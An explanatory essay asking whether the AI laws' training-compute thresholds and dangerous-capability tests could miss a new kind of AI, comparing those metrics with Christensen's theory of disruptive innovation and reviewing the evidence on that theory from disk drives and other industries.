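# Could compute thresholds and capability tests miss a new kind of AI?

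## What do today's AI risk metrics measure, and what would count as a new paradigm?

Governments and AI companies use two kinds of measurement to decide which AI systems need extra scrutiny. The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. The second is performance on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Leading developers have built these tests into their safety policies.

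Both measures came into use alongside large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it is less clear whether they would suit whatever comes next. Research on disruptive innovation, a theory that the business scholar Clayton Christensen developed in the 1990s, holds that established firms tend to overlook technologies that start out worse on the usual measures but improve in other ways. If regulators and safety teams share that weakness, their metrics could produce a miss, meaning a failure to flag a dangerous system.

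### How developers train and use a model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct next token more likely. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The model learns grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help with prediction.

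A pretrained model can continue a text, but it needs further training to follow instructions. For this training, Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, used examples of good answers and human preferences between answers. The team avoided more complex reinforcement learning (RL) because it tended to be less stable and harder to scale. Developers have since come to rely much more on RL. In RL, the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes whatever led to a good score more likely next time. Unlike pretraining, which trains the model to imitate existing text, RL can reward a solution that nobody has written down.

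Using the model after training is called inference. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, but generating each token still takes roughly two operations per parameter. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more inference compute on the same question.

### How to count training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining there is a rule of thumb, which *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies as the standard approximation:

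training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and went through about 15.6 trillion tokens of text:

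6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the Llama Team's figure and is almost 50 times the compute Meta used for the largest Llama 2. It is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. To reach 10^26, Meta would have needed to train a model with about 1.07 trillion parameters on the same text, or the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

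A model's total parameter count alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only their active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 40 billion per token would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, which is below all the thresholds just mentioned.

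The formula also leaves out the compute used for RL, which a developer has to add from records of hardware use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or more in practice, because chips run below their rated speed in real training.

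### Which thresholds the law sets

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and singles out those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to be in that class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model also qualifies if tests and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

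In the United States, the figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. States adopted the figure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That July, the governor of Illinois signed a law that *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes as part of a state-led push for a national framework in lieu of federal rules. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and opened registration under it in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws both start on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only the European and Californian thresholds are in force.

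The three state laws share a template. Each applies to models above 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. The laws differ mainly on audits and reporting deadlines. Only Illinois requires outside audits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours.

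| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Duties above the threshold | Added duties above $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | No revenue test |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each released model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risk; report the results of risk assessments |
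| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a risk framework; summarise risks from internal use, by default every three months; register with the state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | File a disclosure statement from 2027; publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

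The state laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer that crosses the 10^26 compute threshold but has small revenues has light duties. In New York, the civil penalty for missing reports and unreported incidents applies only to large frontier developers (New York State Senate, 2026).

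The state laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out for California. A recital of the EU Act also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting pretraining alone. At the time, fine-tuning typically used around 1% as much compute as pretraining, developers repeat it many times for a single model, and the statistical evidence linking compute to performance concerned pretraining. None of the four laws counts the inference compute a finished model uses to answer users' questions.

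### What a capability trigger adds

A capability trigger is a level of tested or expected ability at which a developer's safety policy requires new safeguards. For instance, a company might commit to guarding a model's parameters more tightly once the model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A compute threshold is based on an input, which a developer can work out from its own plans and hardware bills. Capability has to be measured by testing a model that already exists, and a poor test gives an unreliable result. Test results are also easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer could adjust its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less able, whereas using less compute with the same method makes the model perform worse. But a capability test measures something much closer to the harm people worry about.

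The laws first use compute to determine which developers must assess their models, then rely on capability tests for the assessment. New York's act requires large developers to define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them decide where to set those thresholds. Under the state laws, developers have no legal duty to test a system below 10^26 operations, even if it would have scored highly. The EU's other two routes avoid this gap if someone notices the model.

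### The case for compute as a first filter

Even Heim and Koessler, who make the fullest case for using training compute to estimate AI risk, call it a "very crude proxy" and conclude that it should not decide which safety measures a developer must take. Their case rests on three relationships. More compute goes with lower loss, a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Lower loss goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk, through misuse or because more people depend on the system. All three relationships are imperfect. Capabilities sometimes jump while loss falls smoothly, bigger models have done worse on a few tasks, and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can cope.

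Their reasons for using compute anyway are practical. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, early enough to have security in place when the run starts. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the code or the data. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold leaves out start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the hardware for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic assumptions about chip prices. Regulators in other fields also use thresholds that don't measure harm directly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from platforms with 45 million monthly users.

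This protection for small developers weakens over time, though. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar on machine-learning chips has been doubling about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

A second argument for compute thresholds is that the alternatives are worse. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the newsletter Transformer, argues that measuring dangerous capabilities directly would require slow and expensive tests on every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Counting users, or waiting for a model's "demonstrated impact", gives an answer only after release. The article favors testing every model above a compute threshold and restricting only those that the tests show to be dangerous.

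This is probably the more persuasive of the two arguments, since it requires only that compute be a better measure than the others available before training. But it depends on the factual premise that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models with the most compute. Transformer supports this premise with the record of frontier language models up to the time of writing, which covers only one way of building AI. California's legislature was more cautious, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

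### Three degrees of novelty

An AI paradigm is the prevailing way of building systems, including where their capability comes from. People often announce new paradigms, but the word covers changes that would affect the metrics very differently. Heim and Koessler name three developments that could loosen the tie between compute and risk: algorithms that need less compute, a smaller role for pretraining, and a move away from deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies all current language models. If the second category is broadened slightly, the three form a usable scale for comparing such changes.

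The mildest change is a rise in algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, as engineers find better data and better designs. This is not a new paradigm, because the method is the same and more compute still produces more capability. But a model trained with the threshold amount of compute becomes more capable each year. If efficiency rose tenfold, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25, far below the threshold in all three states. A regulator could in principle respond by lowering the threshold, but that would cover more small developers.

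The next case is a new source of capability added to the same models. The neural network and its pretraining remain, but much of the improvement now comes from large-scale RL, long reasoning at inference, or software tools that the model can operate. Lowering the compute threshold is a poor response, because training compute misses part of what makes the system capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. If the enhancement took only 1% more compute, counting it would barely change the total. Regulators would need to measure something else as well, such as inference compute. This is a partial change of paradigm, because the source of the added capability is new but the underlying models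 are familiar.

The furthest step, and the only one that replaces the paradigm outright, is a different way of learning. The formula above assumes a set of parameters, a body of tokens and a training run that ends. A system that kept learning while in use would have no final compute total to compare with a threshold. One that learned as much from a thousand examples as today's models do from a billion might need so little compute that no workable threshold could catch it. Legal definitions could also miss a new kind of system, whatever its compute. The state laws apply only to models "trained on a broad data set", which arguably excludes a system that learned mainly from its own experience.

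Real inventions will not always fit on one step. For example, a new network design may begin as a way to save money and turn out to learn things that the old one could not. The practical test is what a regulator would have to change to keep the metric working: the number, the list of things to count, or the choice of compute as the yardstick. Heim and Koessler expected any such shift to come gradually, which would leave time to adjust, but they gave little evidence for this.

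## Why, according to disruption theory, do established firms' metrics miss a rising technology?

A gradual shift gives people time to adjust only if someone notices it. Christensen based his theory of disruptive innovation on industries where the leading firms had years to react and tracked their products' performance closely, but still lost their lead.

*Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995), the magazine article that introduced the theory, argues that customers largely decide where a company invests. Before managers approve a project, they ask whether customers want it, how big the market will be and whether it will make money. The better they are at answering these questions, the more closely the company's spending follows the wishes of its existing customers. The theory is therefore about why well-run companies fail.

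### How a worse product wins

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) describes how an industry's main customers judge products by a few measures, which the leading firms compete to improve. Each measure has a performance trajectory, a path of improvement over time. Intel's microprocessors, for example, got about 20% faster each year from 1979 to 1994. Christensen calls any innovation that continues such a path "sustaining", even if it is radical and expensive.

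The leaders improve their products faster than their customers' needs grow, because better products earn higher margins. Many customers end up with more performance than they can use. Meanwhile, another firm sells a product that is worse on the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or easier to use. The main customers don't want it, but it survives because other people do. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015), which restates the theory after two decades of loose usage, names two places where this can happen. One is the low end of an existing market, where some buyers will accept a product that is merely good enough. The other is a new market, where the buyers previously had no such product. For example, while Xerox was selling large photocopiers to corporations, school librarians made do with carbon paper until affordable personal copiers arrived in the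 late 1970s.

Established firms lose their lead when the new product becomes good enough for their main customers, who then switch and also pay less. Christensen and colleagues also explain why the newcomers keep improving the product. Several newcomers usually share the niche, and the established firms' high prices keep them profitable until those firms withdraw. The newcomers then undercut one another, and the more capable ones look for customers who pay more.

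The 2015 article defines disruption narrowly. It excludes Uber's taxi service, which began by offering a better ride to people who already took taxis, and Tesla, which started with buyers willing to spend $70,000 or more on a car. If a product beats the leaders on their own measures, the theory predicts that they will notice and fight back, usually successfully. In Christensen's disk-drive data, only 6% of the entrants that attacked this way succeeded. A product can follow a disruptive path and still fail, as many online retailers did in the late 1990s.

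### What the numbers showed in 1981

Disk drives store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks. Christensen compiled the specifications of every model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994, a period in which the disks shrank several times. In 1981 the standard drive for minicomputers, desk-side machines much smaller than a mainframe, had 8-inch disks. A drive with 5.25-inch disks had been on the market for less than a year. Christensen compares a typical model of each:

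| Measure | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes | 8-inch |
| Access time (delay in reaching data) | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds | 8-inch |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 | 8-inch |
| Size | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches | 5.25-inch |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds | 5.25-inch |
| Price per drive | $3,000 | $2,000 | 5.25-inch |

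Minicomputer makers cared about capacity, speed and cost per megabyte. They had no reason to buy the smaller 5.25-inch drive, which held a sixth as much, took more than five times as long to reach data and cost four times as much per megabyte. Makers of desktop computers cared more about size, weight and the price of the whole drive. Seagate, which launched the 5.25-inch drive, designed it to match the size of an existing floppy-disk drive, according to the Computer History Museum's article *1980*.

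Cost per megabyte and price per drive rank the two products in opposite orders. Cost per megabyte was accurate only for customers with enough data to use all of the capacity they bought. Someone who needed only 10 megabytes would have paid $3,000 for the larger drive and left five-sixths of it empty. That is $300 per megabyte used, against $200 for the smaller drive.

The smaller drive then caught up with what minicomputer makers needed. In 1980 they wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, and the capacity of a typical minicomputer's drive grew by about 25% a year. The capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year. If the smaller drive starts at 10 megabytes and the requirement at 40, the two lines cross after about seven and a half years:

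10 × 1.5^t = 40 × 1.25^t, so t = ln 4 / ln 1.2 ≈ 7.6 years

Anyone plotting the small drive's shortfall each year would have seen it grow from 30 megabytes to about 47 over the first four of those years, then disappear in less than four more. The ratio between the two capacities gives a better warning because it shrinks from the start.

Christensen measures the capacity buyers needed by the capacity that came with a mid-priced computer. That reflects what buyers chose at the going price, so it is a rough stand-in for need, and his claim that the leaders overshot depends on it. The commercial outcome is clearer. By 1985 only half the makers of 8-inch drives had introduced a 5.25-inch model, and of the four leaders, only Micropolis became a significant producer of the smaller drives. The 8-inch drive had earlier displaced the 14-inch drive, and every independent maker of 14-inch drives eventually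 left the industry.

### When a niche product becomes a threat

Many cheap, inferior products never disrupt a market. In *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), the strategy scholar Ron Adner examined when such products do, using a model of customers' preferences. It assumes that customers need a minimum level of performance and value each further improvement less. In this model, disruption requires that improvements made for niche customers also matter to the main customers, while improvements made for the main customers do little for the niche. The main customers must also have enough performance already that they would prefer a lower price to further improvement.

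Disk drives fit this description. Desktop and minicomputer users both wanted more capacity, so every gain Seagate made for the desktop brought its drive closer to the larger minicomputer market. Extra capacity in an 8-inch drive didn't help computer makers whose machines had no room for it. If the two groups had wanted entirely different things, both drives could have kept improving without competing. Christensen and colleagues make a similar point about Netflix, which began by posting DVDs to film enthusiasts. Blockbuster's customers rented new releases on impulse, so Blockbuster could have safely ignored Netflix if Netflix had never moved into streaming.

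In Adner and Zemsky's formal economic model (*Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition*, 2005), the threat of disruption depends on how fast the technologies advance, but also on how many firms use each one, how large the market segments are, and whether firms can charge different customers different prices. Most of these are facts about the market, which no test of the product would reveal.

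### Why the leaders did not respond

Writers on disruption often run together four reasons why a leading firm fails to respond, and better measurement would fix only some of them.

The simplest reason is that the firm measures the wrong dimension. Christensen estimated what different buyers paid in 1988 for each feature of a disk drive, using a statistical method that divides a product's price among its features. Mainframe customers paid $1.65 for an extra megabyte, and portable-computer customers paid $1.17. Portable and desktop customers paid a high price for each cubic inch of size reduction, while mainframe and minicomputer customers paid nothing for it. If a firm scores designs by what its mainframe customers will pay, making a drive smaller never raises its score. Adding the missing dimension would fix this, but it is hard to know which dimension to add before anyone has a use for it.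 The early makers of 5.25-inch drives found the desktop market by trial and error, and the largest initial market for 1.8-inch drives turned out to be portable heart monitors.

A firm can also measure the right thing but misjudge how it will change. The classic account, Richard Foster's *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), argues that performance follows an S-shaped curve as engineers put more effort into a technology. Progress is slow while they learn, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a physical limit. A new technology on the flat early part of its curve can look hopeless beside an old one on the steep part, and anyone who extrapolates from their current rates of progress will back the wrong one. Measuring more dimensions of performance would not solve this forecasting problem, because the firm has to estimate how fast each technology will improve and how much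 performance users will need. Even Christensen's followers don't claim to do this reliably. In *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, written for the Christensen Institute, Ojomo (2025) concedes that the improvement of transistors, small steel mills and Netflix was difficult to predict.

Christensen accepted the S-curves but found that established firms could cope with them. Manufacturers saw as early as 1965 that ferrite read-write heads were approaching a limit. IBM and its rivals led the switch to thin-film heads, each spending more than $100 million on them. In an earlier article, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen argued that newcomers have the advantage in new product designs, not in new components. Drawing two S-curves on one chart also assumes that both technologies compete on the same measure from the beginning,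 but the small drives at first competed on a different one.

In other cases the firm sees the new technology clearly but has no incentive to pursue it. Seagate, by then an established firm, had working prototypes of a still smaller 3.5-inch drive in early 1985, less than a year after a Scottish company introduced the first one. Its marketers showed the prototypes to existing customers, who wanted 40 to 60 megabytes and had little interest in a drive that held 20. The executives canceled the project because they expected more revenue from 5.25-inch drives. By the time Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth. Christensen judged that the executives had understood their own market very accurately.

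Established disk-drive makers had good financial reasons to stay with their existing markets. Makers of 14-inch drives earned gross margins of about 60%, compared with about 25% on desktop drives. A company with $4 billion in sales must also find another $800 million to grow by 20%, and no new market is that large. Christensen and Bower found that established firms in the industry led even in radical technologies whenever existing customers wanted them, while projects without customers stalled for lack of resources. A better metric would not have changed the financial case at Seagate. Christensen's remedy is a separate unit, small enough for small orders to matter to it.

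An organization's routines can also filter out information it needs. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to print circuit patterns on silicon. An architectural innovation changes how a product's parts work together while leaving the parts themselves largely familiar. Firms tend to divide their engineers into teams by component, and those teams stop asking how the parts interact because the answer has stayed the same for years. When engineers at Kasper, an established maker, examined a new aligner from Canon, they judged it a copy of their own machine. This was partly a failure of measurement, because the engineers had the evidence but judged it by criteria from their older design, which gave no weight to the redesigned mechanism that made Canon's machine better. Henderson and Clark argue that firms find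 it difficult to recognize when such knowledge is outdated because it is part of their structure and procedures.

Christensen doubted that routines explained the disk-drive failures, since the same firms had managed new designs when their customers asked for them. His strongest evidence is the quality of the products that the leaders brought out late. Henderson had found that the established aligner makers' new machines were inferior to the newcomers', as one would expect if they had misunderstood the technology. But the 8-inch drives that established firms introduced in 1981 performed almost identically to the newcomers', so those firms evidently knew how to build the product and had put off doing so. The comparison is imperfect because the successful newcomers in aligners brought experience from other markets, while most new drive makers were start-ups run by people from the established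 firms. Still, it suggests that when an established firm responds late, a good product is a sign of weak incentives and a poor one is a sign of misunderstanding.

### What the theory predicts about metrics

The theory implies four things about a disruptive technology and the metric that an industry already uses, each of which could prove false:

1. When the technology first appears, it scores worse than the established one on that metric.
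2. It already scores better on some other measure, and an identifiable group of users chooses it for that reason.
3. Its score on the established metric then rises faster than the main users' requirements.
4. The main users begin to switch once it meets those requirements, even if the established technology still scores higher.

Disruption theory predicts that a new technology may displace the leader without ever reaching the top of a ranking, so a ranking is a poor way to detect the threat. Comparing the technology's score with what the leader's customers need would give earlier warning, if someone is collecting scores for a product sold to other people.

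Christensen's account also implies that metrics should work well for sustaining changes, including difficult ones such as thin-film heads. Whether a metric misses a technology should therefore depend little on how radical the engineering is. The account would be weaker if established firms regularly overlooked technologies that scored well from the start, or if newcomers often won by beating those firms on the usual measures. Christensen and colleagues admit that Uber won this way, but they call it an outlier and attribute much of its success to regulation that had discouraged taxi companies from innovating.

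A fair test of disruption theory has to identify the neglected measure, and the users who value it, before the outcome is clear, because almost any upset can look like disruption afterwards. This is one reason the theory's record is disputed. The test also has to establish what the leading firm knew. Seagate's executives had seen the 3.5-inch drive and turned it down, so their delay is evidence about incentives but little evidence about whether their metrics could detect a threat.

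## How well has disruption theory stood up to evidence?

Christensen drew his theory mainly from disk drives and then applied it to dozens of other industries. Researchers have since re-examined his examples and collected data on whole industries, and a few have tried to predict outcomes with the theory. Their results support it much less strongly than its fame suggests. Most of the results also concern why firms fail rather than whether the firms' measurements misled them.

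### Christensen's own cases

In 2014 the Harvard historian Jill Lepore attacked disruption theory in The New Yorker. Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* describes her article as essentially a fact-check of Christensen's case studies, which she found weak in several ways. According to King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, she also thought the theory had become a kind of secular religion because it soothed people's fear of financial collapse by explaining why great firms rise and fall. Christensen disagreed angrily, though he accepted that people stretched the idea to "justify whatever they wanted to do in the first place". A year later, he and his colleagues added that critics sometimes attack shortcomings that newer versions of the theory have already addressed. That answers complaints about how the theory was worded in 1997, but not complaints about the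 facts of a case, because the newer versions still rest on many of the same cases.

*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (King and Baatartogtokh, 2015) tested the theory more systematically. It surveyed 79 experts on all 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. Each example had at least one expert. More than half of the experts were academics, and the others were writers of industry histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries. They answered anonymously and didn't learn that the subject was disruption until the end. If experts on the same example disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favored the theory.

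| Element of the theory | What the experts judged | Cases that fit, out of 77 | A case that did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Whether established firms were improving before the innovation arrived | 53 (69%) | Local butchers, whose tools had not changed for decades |
| Overshoot | Whether they improved faster than most customers could absorb | 17 (22%) | Surgery before endoscopy |
| Ability to respond | Whether they could have made a simpler, cheaper and profitable product, with no legal barrier | 47 (61%) | Postal services facing email |
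| Floundering | Whether leading firms lost significant market share as a result | 48 (62%) | Department stores facing catalog sales |
| All four | | 7 (9%) | |

The seven cases that met all four conditions included Salesforce, QuickBooks and Amazon. The total was low largely because only 17 cases met the overshoot condition. When King and Baatartogtokh asked whether surgery had exceeded its customers' needs, a doctor who studied the health-care business replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" In other industries, needs grew along with performance. Users of office computer networks, for example, found uses for each increase in speed.

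The experts described other causes. In at least 40% of the cases, changed conditions had made operating at large scale more profitable, as railroads did for the big meatpackers. In at least 30%, so many newcomers rushed into a market that one of them was likely to find the best business model, even though established firms were searching just as hard.

The economist Joshua Gans objected to the study's scoring about a week after its publication, in the Digitopoly post *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He argued that disruption theory is about well-run firms, so the 24 cases in which the leaders weren't improving should be excluded from the test instead of counting against the theory. He also considered overshoot a side issue, because a firm can serve its customers exactly as well as they wish and still lose them. His third objection, unlike the first two, would make the theory harder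 to confirm. He thought floundering was too mild an outcome for a theory about the failure of firms, and wanted to count only blows from which a firm never recovered.

Gans proposed counting how many of the 53 remaining cases ended in failure. By the survey's milder definition of failure, at least 24 did (53 + 48 − 77), or 45%. That is far higher than 9%, though a stricter definition would lower it. Gans accepted that the cases as a whole did not fully support Christensen.

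Baatartogtokh replied in a comment on the post that overshoot could not be a side issue, because Christensen's own explanation of how newcomers get their opening depends on it. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor picked the 77 cases themselves, which made the test unusually favorable to the theory.

Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman responded to the study in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of essays in MIT Sloan Management Review, which had also published the study. Vázquez Sampere, of IE Business School, objected that the theory has more than the four elements tested and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The first objection doesn't help his argument, since testing more elements could only have reduced the number of cases that satisfied all of them. The second has some merit because, with about as many experts as cases, many of the verdicts probably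 rest on one person's judgment. King and Baatartogtokh had already argued that a few random errors would not change the overall picture. That is true, but a shared tendency to misremember could change it.

Vázquez Sampere also counted more than 40 articles that had tested or challenged the theory, whereas the study had claimed that few had. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues later came close to agreeing with the critics on this point. Their review of the theory's history, *Disruptive Innovation* (2018), found 1,024 academic articles that cited the theory's founding works but concluded that empirical research had rarely engaged with its main arguments.

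Zuckerman, of MIT, took the same view of overshoot as Gans. Dropping overshoot probably does rescue the theory as an account of why firms fail, but it weakens the claim about metrics, because overshoot is the reason a leader's favorite measure would stop mattering to customers. If customers in most industries still wanted more of the performance that the leaders were measuring, the leaders were measuring something relevant and lost for other reasons.

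### What happened to the disk-drive makers

Disruption theory was developed largely from the disk-drive industry, where the trade publication *Disk/Trend Report* recorded nearly every firm. *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (King and Tucci, 2002) used these records to follow 174 organizations from 1976 to 1995. It found that firms with more production and sales experience were more likely to move to the next size of drive. A firm whose experience was one standard deviation higher had about 86% higher odds of entering the next market in a given year. If serving existing customers makes firms overlook new markets, the most experienced firms should have been the least likely to enter.

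They also checked whether technical leadership on the established measure held firms back. Firms at the top of the market prided themselves on data density, or how tightly a drive packs data onto its disks. Firms with the densest drives were no less likely than others to enter the next market, and they sold more when they did. This is one of the few findings in the literature that connect a firm's score on an old measure to its behavior toward a new product, and it goes against the theory.

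King and Tucci also estimated what would have happened if firms had chosen differently. A typical firm that entered the 5.25-inch market could expect to sell about 87,000 drives later, compared with 6,000 if it had stayed out. A typical firm that stayed out could expect to sell 3,000, compared with 18,000 if it had entered. Some firms may therefore have missed an opportunity by staying out, but they were the less experienced ones. This is uncertain because the estimate ignores the cost of entering and the effect of more firms competing in the market.

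Eight of the ten largest drive makers in 1995 had started with an earlier size of drive, five of them with 14-inch drives. This is compatible with Christensen's finding that every independent maker of 14-inch drives left the industry, because King and Tucci's figures also include companies that built drives for their own computers.

Their study provides less evidence about the top firms, which were Christensen's main subject. They found no significant evidence that the five leading firms in each market moved more slowly, but five firms per transition is a small sample. They also found that firms were less likely to enter the 3.5-inch market than earlier markets, which fits the story of Seagate's canceled project. They suggest that the rapid arrival of new sizes may have kept disk-drive makers unusually alert. If so, an industry that has been stable for decades might do worse.

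Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, compared established firms with newcomers, whereas King and Tucci had compared established firms with one another. He set out to explain a large gap between established firms and newcomers. In a draft of the paper, Igami (2013) reports that only about half of the established firms ever moved to a new size, and that those that did moved about two years after the newcomers.

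Igami's main explanation is cannibalization, the loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product. Suppose a new drive would earn any company $10 million a year, but selling it would cut an established firm's profit on its existing drives by $6 million. A newcomer would gain $10 million and the established firm only $4 million, so the established firm has less reason to hurry. But it also has a motive to move early to keep rivals out.

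To measure these forces, Igami built a model of the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He estimated how readily buyers substituted one drive for the other and what each cost to make, and he inferred the cost of adopting the new drive from when firms adopted it. He then simulated an industry in which firms ignored cannibalization, and found that cannibalization accounts for at least 57% of the gap between established firms and newcomers in adopting the new drive. The estimates also suggest that established firms could introduce the new drive more cheaply than newcomers, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their delay.

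This is strong evidence that a firm can fall behind without misjudging anything, but it can't show how often firms did misjudge, because the model assumes that they all foresaw demand and production costs correctly. In the draft, Igami calls this assumption simplistic but argues that it is unlikely to affect the comparison between established firms and newcomers, since all of them hold the same beliefs. Igami also notes that companies in the industry widely shared a technology roadmap, so the new drives were probably no surprise. The part of the gap that cannibalization doesn't explain is therefore not an estimate of measurement failure, since it could come from anything the simulation left in place.

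### Whether rival technologies cross once

The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis measured the performance of rival technologies over time in several studies. In 2005 they found that technologies improve in sudden jumps between long flat periods, and that the performance paths of two rivals rarely cross just once. A summary of their work gives an example from lighting. Gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

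Irregular progress makes it harder to act on the forecasts that the theory recommends. The calculation that a 5.25-inch drive would meet minicomputer makers' needs after about seven and a half years assumes steady growth of 50% a year. Someone who measured gas-discharge lamps during their flat period would have had no steady growth to project, and might reasonably have dismissed them.

Their 2011 study covered 36 technologies in seven markets. It looked at technologies that first performed worse than the established one, which is where Christensen expects disruption to begin. Established firms introduced these as often as newcomers did. The technologies were not cheaper than the old ones on average, and they rarely displaced the leading firms. Starting from below made displacement less likely. This is fairly reassuring for anyone relying on the usual metric, because a low score was, on the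 whole, a correct sign that a technology would not take over.

Another of Sood and Tellis's results points the other way. *Demystifying Disruption* (2014) reports that new technologies always introduced new dimensions of performance, which became more important in competition over time. Seven markets are too few to establish "always", but this is the best evidence for the idea that an industry's list of measures goes out of date. The old measures may still have captured the new technologies, because a product can be better on a new dimension and also score well on the old ones. Sood and Tellis found that quality mattered more than price to a technology's success, and that even expensive new technologies succeeded when they were superior.

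Old and new technologies also often survived side by side. *Ensuring market entry or survival during disruptive technology innovation* (American Marketing Association, 2021) presents a newer study that starts from this observation and examines when an old technology coexists with its successor and when it declines immediately. If coexistence is common, there may be no well-defined successor for a metric to have missed.

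### Predictions made in advance

Raynor tried to test whether the theory could predict which of 48 new businesses launched by Intel would survive. Researchers who did not know how the ventures had fared read the business plans. They predicted that a venture would survive if it offered either a sustaining innovation in a market where Intel was already established or a disruptive one through an autonomous unit. Christensen and colleagues report in their 2018 review that this rule improved predictions by a statistically significant amount.

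In a second experiment, business students at three universities tried to pick the survivors from sets of six disguised plans. Before they learned the theory, their success rate was no different from the portfolio's survival rate of about 10%. After a basic lesson, their ability to predict success rose by 50%.

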